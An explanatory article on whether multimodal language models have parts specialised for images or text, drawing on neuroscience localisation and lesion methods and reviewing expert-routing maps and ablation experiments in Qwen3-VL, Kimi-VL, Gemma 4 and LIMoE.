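# Modality-specific specialisation in multimodal models, and the use of neuroscience localisation methods to find it

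## How multimodal models process text, images and sound, and how neuroscience locates functions

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one type of input, or modality, such as text, images or sound. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs or voice recordings run on such models. Most multimodal models are language models with extra networks that convert images and sound into a form the language model can process. Modality-specific specialisation is the extent to which different parts of a model process different modalities. A model could use one set of parts for images and another for text, or the same parts for every modality.

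Engineers need to know what the parts of a model do so that they can choose which to delete or skip to make it cheaper, and which to retrain when adapting it to a new kind of image. Many of the methods for finding out come from neuroscience, where researchers have long asked the same question about regions of the brain.

### From a photograph to an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. It might be given a photograph of a shopfront and the question "What word is on the sign?" The model processes its input as tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model represents it as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The model looks up the vectors for the question in a learned table, which has one vector for each token in its vocabulary.

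The photograph first goes through an image encoder, a separate network that cuts it into a grid of small square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The encoder turns the pixels of each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers in which patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter also comes to reflect the other half. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand, often to match pictures to captions.

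An adapter, often a two-layer network, converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model requires. In many models it also merges neighbouring patches; merging every two-by-two block would reduce the 1,024 vectors to 256. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, have the same format as text tokens, but an image token need not match the vector of any actual word.

Images produce a lot of tokens. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available models. One image takes up to 1,280 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, 1,024 in Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL and 280 in Google's Gemma 4. In their set of questions about images, image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1 in Qwen3-VL. Even if a part of that model had no preference for images over text, about 95% of its activity would still be on image tokens, so a raw count of activity is a poor guide to specialisation.

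Image tokens and question tokens now form one sequence, which a single network, the decoder, processes. The decoder is the language model itself. It is a stack of layers (48 in the version of Qwen3-VL that Ge and colleagues ran), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores that token and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and brings in a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the token's vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number. Many recent decoders replace the feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each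 token.

Neither block overwrites the token's vector. Each adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and it explains why researchers can remove a part of a model so cleanly. If they set the output of one head or one neuron to zero, one term drops out of the sum and everything that earlier parts have contributed is still there for later parts to use.

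After the last layer, the decoder uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary. A high-scoring token, perhaps "bakery" here, becomes the start of the answer. The decoder then adds this token to the sequence and repeats the process to produce the next token.

In most decoders, attention heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so when the image comes before the question, information can pass from the image to the question but not back. Visual information has to reach the text positions, where the model forms its answer. Ge and colleagues point out that the same experts process the image, the question and the answer, and that removing an expert everywhere disrupts its role in all three. A component can therefore be essential for answering questions about images even if it operates only on text tokens.

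Sound enters the model in much the same way. Software first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each frequency band for each short slice of time, typically with a new slice every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder turns the slices into vectors, and an adapter converts these into audio tokens. If the encoder and adapter each halve the number of vectors, the 100 slices in a second of speech become 25 tokens. Some models instead translate sound or images into codes from a fixed list and treat the codes as additional vocabulary. In some products that accept speech, a separate program transcribes the recording first, so the language model receives only text, without the pitch, tone of voice or background noise.

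### Inherited and learned specialisation

An image encoder is specialised for images by design, and an audio encoder for sound. Whether the decoder also has parts specialised for particular modalities is an open question, and the answer depends in part on how the decoder was created.

Developers most commonly take a language model already trained on text, attach an encoder through an adapter, and train the adapter on captioned images while the decoder stays frozen. They then usually unfreeze the decoder and train everything on a mixture of images and text. Each neuron and attention head in the decoder therefore had a role in processing text before the model was trained on images. If a neuron later responds to both the word "dog" and a picture of a dog, the adapter may have learned to produce vectors that activate a neuron that already responded to the word. If the decoder stays frozen throughout,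 this is the only available explanation.

Text models also have specialised neurons before they are built into multimodal models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 46 text tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in different domains. A multimodal model whose decoder was first trained on text could therefore answer a question about a picture of a toppling stack of plates using neurons that specialised in physical reasoning before the decoder had any visual input.

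Other developers train one network on several modalities from the start. Such a network has no text-only organisation to which images could be added, so any division of labour has to emerge while the modalities compete for the same weights. Some developers take an intermediate approach, starting with text and adding images partway through training. If a model inherits its decoder from a text model that the developer has released, researchers can compare the same neuron before and after visual training. They cannot do this with a jointly trained model, because it has no earlier text-only version.

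### How imaging finds a region

Researchers have argued for two centuries over whether the brain has specialised parts. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) traces the dispute to the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall, who assigned each mental faculty its own organ in the brain. By the early twentieth century, most researchers agreed that basic sensory and motor functions have specialised regions. In 2010, researchers still disagreed about how exclusive such regions are and whether higher functions have them too.

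Much of her evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow at a resolution approaching a millimetre. Blood flow rises locally where the brain is active. To look for a region that handles faces, researchers show a volunteer faces and, at other times, everyday objects, and search for places that respond more strongly to the faces. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, found such a region on the underside of the brain in 12 of 15 subjects. Later studies found regions that respond to places, bodies and written words.

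Kanwisher emphasises that the face, place and body regions each respond about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else. Researchers can find these regions in nearly any healthy person with a short scan, called a functional localiser, and then measure how the same region responds to new material. To establish that a region is specialised for faces, she argues, researchers must show that it responds more to faces than to other things. In her judgement, most imaging studies had claimed only that faces activate the region more than they activate other regions, which might be true even if the region responded just as strongly to cars.

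Unlike the region for written words, the brain's language network serves several modalities. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, and also supports signed language. It does not respond to arithmetic, logic, computer code or music. A model that receives both text and speech could conceivably have a component specific to one modality, like the region for written words, or one that serves both, like the language network.

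### How damage shows what the brain needs

A region may respond during a task without being necessary for it. Kanwisher writes that studying patients with brain damage is one of the few ways to show that a region is necessary in humans. People with damage in or near the place region have trouble taking in the layout of their surroundings and knowing where they are. Researchers have also briefly disturbed the body region with magnetic pulses from outside the skull, which impaired the perception of bodies but not of faces or the shapes of objects. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all language but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Mahowald and colleagues take this as evidence that these abilities do not depend on the language network.

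Rorden and Karnath (2020) still consider lesion analysis indispensable, as they did in 2004. They reject the argument that it mattered in the nineteenth century only because physicians had no other method, and that brain scanners have since made it obsolete. The method's weakness is that researchers cannot choose where the damage occurs. A stroke seldom destroys all of one functional region and nothing else, so clean results are rare.

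Artificial networks remove that obstacle. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that an experimenter can record every unit at once, inspect every connection and delete only the units of interest. The experimenter can also restore those units and delete others, which a neurologist cannot do. Researchers who study models use "lesion" or "ablation" to mean deliberately removing or replacing a part's output.

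A lesion that harms one task and spares another is weak evidence that the damaged part is specialised for the harmed task, because that task may just be harder and so be affected first by any damage. A double dissociation addresses this problem by showing that removing part A harms task 1 more than task 2, while removing part B does the reverse. The scores below are invented.

| State of the system | Recognising faces (% correct) | Reading words (% correct) |
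|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| Without part A | 55 | 86 |
| Without part B | 88 | 50 |

The row for part B rules out the explanation that faces are simply the more fragile task, because the loss there is in reading. The row for part A alone could not rule this out. *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy* cites real patients who lost the ability to recognise objects but not faces, and others who lost the ability to recognise faces but not objects. The pattern is evidence that the tasks differ in how much they depend on each part. It does not show that part A handles faces alone, or that the two parts share no steps.

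### Degeneracy

Now suppose the system has another part, C, which can also recognise faces. The score on faces is 89 without A and 90 without C, but drops to 35 without both. The ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function is called degeneracy. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand and so can still do after injuring one. The paper distinguishes this from redundancy, which would be using both hands when one is enough.

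Degeneracy can mislead both imaging and lesion studies, as Price and Friston (2002) explain in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*. A scan of a healthy person may show A and C active together, but it can't show whether the task requires both or whether either is enough. A patient who has lost only one of these regions may perform normally, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the lost region has nothing to do with faces. Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between the two methods, including scanning patients after damage to see which regions are still active. Studying multiple lesions also helps, because losing both A and C impairs performance far more than the separate losses combined.

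According to *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), an alternative system may also be inactive during the task, in which case a scan of a healthy brain would miss it, and different people may rely on different systems. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* describes, for example, how some people read aloud by converting spelling to sound by rule while others recognise whole words, and how teaching and practice influence which route a person uses. Two models that differ in their training could likewise reach the same accuracy by different routes, so a lesion result from one may not apply to the other.

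Researchers once hoped that lesions would identify the regions necessary for a task and that imaging would identify the regions sufficient for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy undermined this hope, leading some to conclude that a behaviour may have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient.

### Response, need and computation

Studies of multimodal models often fail to separate three questions that require different experiments: which parts of a model respond to a modality, which parts are necessary for processing it, and whether different parts compute the same thing.

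Recording activity measures selectivity, which is how much more strongly a part responds to one kind of input than to another. Lesions test whether the part is needed, as measured by the loss in performance when it is disabled. Selectivity does not establish need, although researchers may be tempted to infer one from the other because recordings are easy to make. Ge and colleagues found through lesions that the experts used most often were not necessarily the ones that mattered in the models they tested. They describe recent work that assumes otherwise, identifying "vision experts" by how often image tokens use them and then using that label to guide fine-tuning.

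It is harder to tell whether different parts of a model compute the same thing. A model might count apples in a photograph with one set of neurons and apples in a written list with another, yet follow the same procedure in both. It might also use the same neuron in both tasks but for different purposes. The location of activity does not show whether the computation is the same in either case. A lesion that does no harm does not show this either, because another part may have substituted for the lost one, or the lost part's output may never have mattered to the task. Removing the suspected substitute as well helps to separate these explanations. Researchers can also copy a part's activation from a run on the photograph into a run on the list and see whether the model's count changes accordingly.

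## Which experts image and text tokens are sent to

Selectivity is unusually easy to measure in a mixture-of-experts decoder, whose feed-forward blocks are split into experts. Logging the router's choices gives a complete map of which experts process images and which process text. Knowing how the router chooses experts and how training influences those choices helps researchers interpret the map.

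### From scores to experts

The router is a table of numbers with one row for each of the layer's E experts. Each row is as long as a token's vector. When a token with vector h reaches the layer, the router multiplies h by each row, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each expert a score, which is high when h points in much the same direction as that expert's row. If W is the table, the scores are

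g = W h

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(e) = exp(g(e)) / [exp(g(1)) + … + exp(g(E))]

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values and rescales those values so that they again add up to 1. It then runs the token through those k experts and adds their outputs together, using the rescaled values as weights.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token produces the scores 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Softmax gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The first two experts run, with their weights rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. If a slightly different token raises the third score from 0.5 to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second, even though their scores are almost equal. A log of the router's choices records only which experts were chosen, not how close the scores were.

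Ge and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Kimi-VL. Qwen3-VL routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, for a total of 6,144 experts. Gemma 4 also uses 8 of 128, in 30 layers, and each layer has a dense block that processes every token. Kimi-VL uses 6 of 64 in 26 layers, alongside two shared experts that are always active. It scores experts with a sigmoid function, which rates each one independently. In all three models, the router's only input is the token's vector, with no label for image or text, so any separation of the modalities comes from differences between the vectors.

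### Load balancing

Without intervention, routers tend to collapse. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more, while the other experts take up memory but process few tokens. Developers prevent this in two main ways.

The older method is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the training objective. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

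penalty = Σ over experts of (average p(e) over the N tokens in the batch − 1/E)²

The penalty is zero only when every expert has the same average probability, and a coefficient sets its weight relative to the model's main task. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the model with a similar auxiliary loss.

Kimi-VL instead has a learned bias for each expert, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score before picking the top k. During training, the bias rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many. It stays in the finished model, so it continues to send some tokens to experts that would not otherwise receive them. Some of the experts on Kimi-VL's map may receive their image tokens because of the bias, which researchers can test by switching it off.

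Balancing can also erase specialisation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a language model balanced within small batches used the same experts for every topic. A small batch may contain only one or two topics, so an expert that handled only chemistry would not get its share of tokens from a batch about football.

Neither method accounts for modality. If 18 of every 19 tokens come from images, a router can get close to perfect balance by spreading the image tokens evenly, wherever it sends the text tokens.

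### Experts in LIMoE

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues at Google ran into this problem when they built LIMoE, which they call the first large-scale multimodal mixture of experts (*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, 2022). They trained a single network from scratch to process both images and text. LIMoE learns to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pictures and captions, but it does not answer questions.

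The training batches held 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. Each expert could accept only a fixed number of tokens per batch, and no expert processed the excess. In one standard set-up, a router could distribute image tokens perfectly, drop every text token, and still bring a conventional balancing loss to within 0.5% of its minimum.

To fix this, Mustafa and colleagues added two penalties that apply to each modality separately. Both use entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one expert and highest, at log E, when it is spread evenly over all E experts. The first penalty lowers the entropy for each token, so that the router concentrates the token's probability on few experts. Used alone, this penalty sent all the text to one expert. The second raises the entropy of the routing probabilities averaged over all text tokens, so that the text as a whole uses several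 experts. It stops applying once that entropy reaches a threshold τ. Since an even spread over S experts has entropy log S, a threshold of log 4 requires at least four experts for text. When they varied τ, the number of text experts was close to the minimum that τ required. The number of text experts in LIMoE therefore largely reflects the designers' choice of τ, and is weak evidence of how many experts text needs.

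Some experts came to process almost only text or almost only images, although the router was given no rule for assigning experts to modalities. Others processed both, and these were the majority in two small models with eight experts per layer. In the largest model, some image experts specialised in patches showing eyes, hands, textures, food or doors. In a 32-expert model with the threshold at log 4, about four experts could handle most text tokens, while images required almost all 32.

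Mustafa and colleagues also tried assigning the experts by hand, with 5 reserved for text and 27 for images. Accuracy at classifying photographs without task-specific training was 56.8%, against 56.9% for the shared pool. For matching pictures to captions, the split that the router learned was therefore no better than a simple one set in advance. The fixed version was also more stable and did not need the entropy penalties. Some later vision-language designs, including MoIIE (2025) and SMoES (2026), also build modality into the assignment of experts.

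### How the measure shapes the map

Comparing rates of use instead of raw counts corrects for image tokens outnumbering text tokens. Let P(e|image) be the fraction of a layer's expert selections for image tokens that go to expert e, and P(e|text) the same fraction for text tokens. If the router used all experts equally for both kinds of token, both fractions would equal 1/E, where E is the number of experts in the layer. With 128 experts, that is 0.78%.

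The simplest measure is the raw text share, the percentage of an expert's tokens that are text. At Qwen3-VL's ratio of 18 image tokens to 1 text token, it is 1/19, or 5.3%, for an expert with no preference. Ge and colleagues therefore use a balanced text share,

P(e|text) / (P(e|image) + P(e|text))

which is 50% for an expert with no preference, whatever the mix of tokens. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, use a specialisation score,

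(P(e|text) − P(e|image)) / (P(e|text) + P(e|image))

which runs from −1 for images only to +1 for text only. It is the balanced share on a different scale: double the share and subtract 1. The table works out all three measures for five imaginary experts, given 18 image tokens for each text token.

| Expert's preference | Raw text share | Balanced text share | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
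| Text, 10 to 1 | 35.7% | 90.9% | +0.82 |
| Text, 3 to 1 | 14.3% | 75% | +0.50 |
| None | 5.3% | 50% | 0 |
| Images, 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 25% | −0.50 |
| Images, 10 to 1 | 0.6% | 9.1% | −0.82 |

Even an expert with a tenfold preference for text looks like an image expert when judged by the raw share of its tokens that are text. Ge and colleagues report that, on their data, this share is below 5% for 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts.

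They attribute the raw share to Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), who had mapped the same three models in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*. But Marsili, Kang and colleagues sampled 3,840 image tokens and 3,840 text tokens. The raw and balanced shares are identical when the numbers are equal, so the objection does not affect their published map. It would apply to raw shares computed from ordinary prompts containing images.

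### Maps of four models

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained a 13.5-billion-parameter model from scratch to generate text and images. Each layer has 256 experts, and a router sends each token to 16 of them. Half of the trillion training tokens were text, and the rest came from video, captioned images and a small amount of video labelled with actions. They then recorded which experts the router chose for web text and images that the model had not seen. They labelled an expert "text" or "vision" if the router chose it more than three times as often for that modality as for the other, and labelled the rest "multimodal".

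Text experts were the largest group, although the training included an auxiliary loss to even out expert usage. They dominated the early layers, while later layers had more vision experts and more multimodal ones. Tong and colleagues interpret this as the model first processing each modality separately and then combining them. The increase in multimodal experts fits this interpretation better than the increase in vision experts does, because vision experts in late layers would still be processing images separately.

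They connect the surplus of text experts to their scaling experiments. In dense models, the best model size for a given computing budget grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision, so language benefited more from extra parameters. The vision experts were general-purpose, with the same ones active when the model described an image and when it generated one. The correlation between the two patterns of use was at least 0.90 in the layers they compared.

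Learned routing also did better here than a fixed split. A model with one feed-forward block for text and another for images had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.06. A mixture of experts with the same computation per token had a perplexity of 12.49 and followed image descriptions more closely. Mixtures of experts have more parameters for the same computation, so the gain may not come from the routing alone. LIMoE avoided this problem by comparing two versions with 32 experts each, and found no gain from learned routing.

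The other three models are Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4. Marsili and colleagues plotted the text share of every expert in each model. If experts had no preference for a modality, the plot would have a single peak near 50%. Qwen3-VL had two peaks, one at 0–5% text with 462 experts and another at 60–65% with 433. The second peak is well short of 100%, so a typical text-leaning expert in Qwen3-VL still processes many image tokens. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest single-peaked one, rejected a single peak for both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Kimi-VL's distribution was close to single-peaked, which they suggest may be because it has half as many experts per layer.

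Ge and colleagues counted the experts whose balanced share was very high or very low. They also counted vision-exclusive experts, defined as those that image tokens use more than ten times as often as text tokens do and more often than the uniform rate of 1/E.

| Model | Experts | At most 5% text | At least 95% text | Vision-exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 | 89 | 727 (11.8%) |
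| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 | 9 | 144 (8.7%) |
| Gemma 4 | 3,840 | 292 | 521 | 123 (3.2%) |

A text share of 5% means a 19-to-1 preference for images, so all 983 experts in the first row meet the tenfold condition. Only 727 experts are vision-exclusive, so at least 256 of the 983 must fail the other condition because they process few image tokens, even though they process almost nothing else. In Qwen3-VL, the vision-exclusive experts receive 24.8% of image-token selections, about twice their share under uniform routing, and 0.6% of text-token selections in the same prompts.

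Even so, many of the experts that process the most image tokens also process text. The 16 experts with the highest image load in each layer of Qwen3-VL total 768, of which 344 are vision-exclusive and 424 are dual-use. The two groups receive similar shares of image-token selections, 16.5% and 17.7% respectively.

The direction of the imbalance differs between models. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL have many more strongly image-leaning experts than strongly text-leaning ones, while Gemma 4 and the model of Tong and colleagues have many more strongly text-leaning ones. Image tokens are also more concentrated in Gemma 4, where 16 experts per layer receive 73% of their selections, compared with 34% in Qwen3-VL. Language's greater need for parameters would not by itself explain why the models differ.

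The two maps of Qwen3-VL also differ. Marsili and colleagues found 462 experts with a text share of up to 5%, while Ge and colleagues found 983, although their measures should be equivalent. The most likely reason is that they used different text. Ge and colleagues took their text tokens from prompts that accompany images, which are mostly short questions about what a picture shows. Marsili and colleagues took theirs from text-only questions on medicine, mathematics, law and other subjects, and more varied text reaches more experts. Ge and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this explanation. For ordinary text without images, 1 to 4% of expert selections go to the vision-exclusive experts, compared with 0.6% for text in image prompts. An expert that appears exclusive to vision may therefore handle kinds of text that were missing from the sample.

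The choice of text may also help explain why one map of Kimi-VL shows 208 strongly image-leaning experts and the other shows a nearly single-peaked distribution. The two findings are compatible in any case, since a distribution with one peak can have a long tail.

### Pictures made of text

Vision-exclusive experts might respond to visual content even when it reaches the model as text. Ge and colleagues tested this with ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form an image. They presented each of 300 concepts in several ways, including as ASCII text, as a picture of that text, and as a caption.

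In the three models, ASCII art went to the vision-exclusive experts at 0.8 to 1.2 times the uniform rate, far more often than captions did. Ge and colleagues conclude that these experts respond to runs of non-linguistic characters, whether or not the characters depict anything. When they shuffled the characters within each line, which destroys the picture, the routing stayed almost the same. They measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Intact and shuffled ASCII art differed by 0.011 to 0.014 bits, while ASCII art and any other kind of text differed by 0.3 to 0.5 bits.

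The control shows that the shapes in the ASCII art were not the reason its tokens were sent to these experts. It is weaker evidence about how the experts would handle a shape the model had recognised, because Qwen3-VL could barely read the art as text. It chose the right concept from four options 31.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 60.7% when it was given the same art as an image.

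### Meaning or geometry

Researchers also disagree about what routing reveals in text-only language models. Some think experts specialise by subject, so that medical questions go to medical experts. Wang and colleagues argue that routing follows the geometry of the tokens' vectors, and matches human categories only where the geometry does.

Their starting point is that the router only multiplies and adds. For two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂,

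‖W h₁ − W h₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch one. If the vectors are close together, the scores must be close too. Wang and colleagues derive a tighter bound, which concentrates on the directions in which the vectors vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. Their abstract claims that similar vectors are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert usage. The bound and the measurements support only sufficiency, and the paper itself notes that tokens with very different vectors sometimes go to the same experts.

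They then show that routing can track content poorly. They examined which experts processed 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. A model's writing style apparently affected routing as much as the problem did. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b processed a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, its later layers sent both to nearly the same experts. The routing diverged once the model began generating an answer.

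*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), by a different group, reaches a related conclusion. According to Wang and colleagues and Ge and colleagues, it reports that a stable "standing committee" of experts processes most of the tokens in every subject, while peripheral experts are somewhat sensitive to subject.

The best evidence that meaning affects which experts tokens are sent to comes from Marsili and colleagues' work on images. Using 200 classes of small photographs, they compared the experts that each pair of classes regularly activated. Classes with related meanings shared more experts, including some pairs that look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. Across all 19,900 pairs, the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was −0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Text tokens were routed more like others of the same part of speech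 than like others on the same subject.

These findings are consistent with the geometric account. An image encoder that has learned from captions may well give related objects similar vectors, and the router will then send them to similar experts. The ASCII result also fits, since shuffling a line keeps the same characters and probably changes the vectors little. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes a description between the two views, in which each expert handles a collection of narrow topics scattered across different subjects. An expert might then process medical images consistently without specialising in medicine more broadly.

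Marsili and colleagues also tested whether their labels were useful. Their method, ExpertLens, finds the ten vocabulary tokens that best match an expert's row in the router, and assigns the expert to a subject if a language model judges at least nine of them to be related to it. The language model sometimes counts digits, brackets or word fragments as evidence. In Qwen3-VL, the method selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for satellite and aerial imagery. The team then trained only the selected experts, the attention weights and other shared parts of the decoder.

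Training only the experts that ExpertLens selected gave a score of 64.6% on mathematics, compared with 63.8% for training the whole model and 60.8% for training the same number of experts chosen at random. The gains over random choice were smaller in medicine (53.7% against 52.0%) and in satellite and aerial imagery (51.9% against 51.3%). Choosing at random from only the experts that ExpertLens had rejected did worse than ExpertLens in those two subjects but matched it on mathematics. Because ExpertLens had selected 45% of all experts for mathematics, training the same number of rejected experts meant training most of them.

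## What vision loses when experts are removed

Ge and colleagues tested whether the experts that process image tokens are also necessary for answering questions about images. They disabled experts in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4 and measured how many of these questions the models still answered correctly.

### Re-routing, zeroing and the scoped lesion

Researchers can disable an expert before or after the router makes its choice. In re-routing, they set the expert's score to minus infinity, so tokens that would have gone to it go to their next-best expert instead. In zeroing, the router chooses as usual, but the layer omits the disabled expert's output from the sum.

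In the earlier example, four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the top two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Re-routing around the first expert means the second and third run instead, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Zeroing the first expert leaves only the second, still weighted 0.27, so the layer usually adds much less to the token's vector. Re-routing tests whether another expert can take over, while zeroing tests whether the model can do without the first expert's contribution.

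Either method normally removes an expert at every token. The scoped lesion, which Ge and colleagues introduced, removes experts at only one type of token. It combines a mask M, which has a 1 for each expert to remove and a 0 for each expert to keep, with a scope, which is either image tokens or text tokens. The lesion disables expert e in layer l for the token at position p if

M(l, e) = 1 and type(p) is in the scope

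Tokens that the model generates count as text, as do the markers before and after an image. A lesion at text tokens therefore affects both how the model reads the question and how it writes the answer, and cannot show which of the two depends on the experts. The markers matter little, since lesions restricted to them changed average accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points in any model.

The five main tests have 120 questions each, so one question is worth 0.8 points. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture, and MMVP uses pairs of pictures that a widely used image encoder tends to confuse. V\* covers small objects, ZoomBench fine details, and TextVQA writing in photographs. Three harder image tests have 100 to 120 questions each. Ge and colleagues used ARC-Easy, which has no images, to check for damage to text processing. They also measured the probability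 the models assigned to captions written by people.

### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

Qwen3-VL's 727 vision-exclusive experts receive about a quarter of image-token selections. Re-routing tokens away from all of them lowered average accuracy on the eight image tests by less than one point. Zeroing them gave much the same result, so the small drop did not depend on other experts replacing them.

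The table shows Qwen3-VL's percentage accuracy after several lesions. The TextVQA column is based on answers that the model wrote out. The last row uses zeroing and the others use re-routing.

| Experts removed | POPE | MMVP | V\* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| 727 vision-exclusive | 92.5 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 53.3 | 83.9 |
| 727 at random | 92.2 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 50.2 | 83.6 |
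| 344 vision-exclusive with high image load | 92.5 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 49.2 | 86.9 |
| 424 dual-use, everywhere | 54.2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| 424 dual-use, image tokens only | 90.8 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 50.8 | 84.7 |
| 424 dual-use, text tokens only | 59.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 21.4 |
| Every expert, image tokens only | 91.7 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 52.5 | 73.1 |

Removing random sets of 727 experts, with the same number in each layer, lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points over the five main tests, more than removing the vision-exclusive set did. The comparison is not quite even, because Ge and colleagues drew the random experts from outside the vision-exclusive set, so text tokens also use them. A rough calculation from the published loads suggests that such a random set handles about 10% of image-token selections and 13% of text-token selections, compared with 24.8% and 0.6% for the vision-exclusive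 experts. Removing the random sets may have done more harm because it disrupted the processing of text.

A comparison with the 727 least-used experts, none of which are vision-exclusive, avoids this problem. Removing them was also nearly harmless. Removing both sets, 24% of all experts, lowered scores by at most 5 points on any test, while removing a random set of that size lowered the V\* score by 11.6 points. Removing experts that handle a quarter of Qwen3-VL's image routing therefore did about as little harm as removing experts that it hardly uses.

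The results for individual tests are noisy. The 344 vision-exclusive experts in the table are a subset of the 727, yet removing those 344 lowered the ZoomBench score by 5.8 points, while removing all 727 lowered it by 1.7. A difference of a few points on one test is therefore weak evidence.

Accuracy can also stay high when removing experts damages the model. When Ge and colleagues removed 213 text-exclusive experts, Qwen3-VL still matched captions to concepts almost perfectly, but its log-odds for the right answer fell from 13.6 to 10.2. The negative log-likelihood of captions is useful here because it reflects changes too small to alter an answer. Removing the vision-exclusive experts raised it by at most 0.02 nats per token, so the model gave each caption token at most about 2% less probability on average.

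The other two models gave similar results. Removing Kimi-VL's 144 vision-exclusive experts raised average accuracy on the main tests by 1.8 points, and removing Gemma 4's 123 lowered it by 1.0 point. Removing random sets of experts changed it by +0.2 and −1.0 points, respectively. The only clear loss in Gemma 4 was 5.8 points on MMVP, where the 95% interval excluded zero. With eight tests on each of three models, one such result could easily arise by chance.

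### The dual-use experts

Among the experts with the highest image load in Qwen3-VL, the 344 vision-exclusive experts and the 424 dual-use experts handle similar shares of image routing. Removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered the average score on the eight image tests by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5 points. Accuracy on POPE, a yes-or-no test, fell to 54.2%, little better than guessing.

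The scoped lesions suggest that the 424 experts matter mainly at text tokens, so the deficit from removing them everywhere is weak evidence that they are the model's real vision experts. Removing them only at image tokens lowered performance by 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for every test included zero. Removing them only at text tokens lowered it by 30.0 points, almost the whole deficit. The negative log-likelihood of captions followed the same pattern, rising by 1.30 nats per token when the experts were removed everywhere, 0.04 when they were removed only at image tokens and 1.11 when they were removed only at text tokens. A rise of 1.11 nats cuts the typical probability of a caption token to about a third of its original value.

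Removing the 424 experts at text tokens also lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a text-only benchmark, by 22 points. These experts therefore contribute to answering questions in general, and scores on image questions fall because the model has to answer them in text.

How often text tokens use an expert does not reliably indicate its importance either. Removing the 768 experts that text tokens use most left POPE at 90.8% and TextVQA at 50.0%. Removing the 424 dual-use experts lowered both scores far more.

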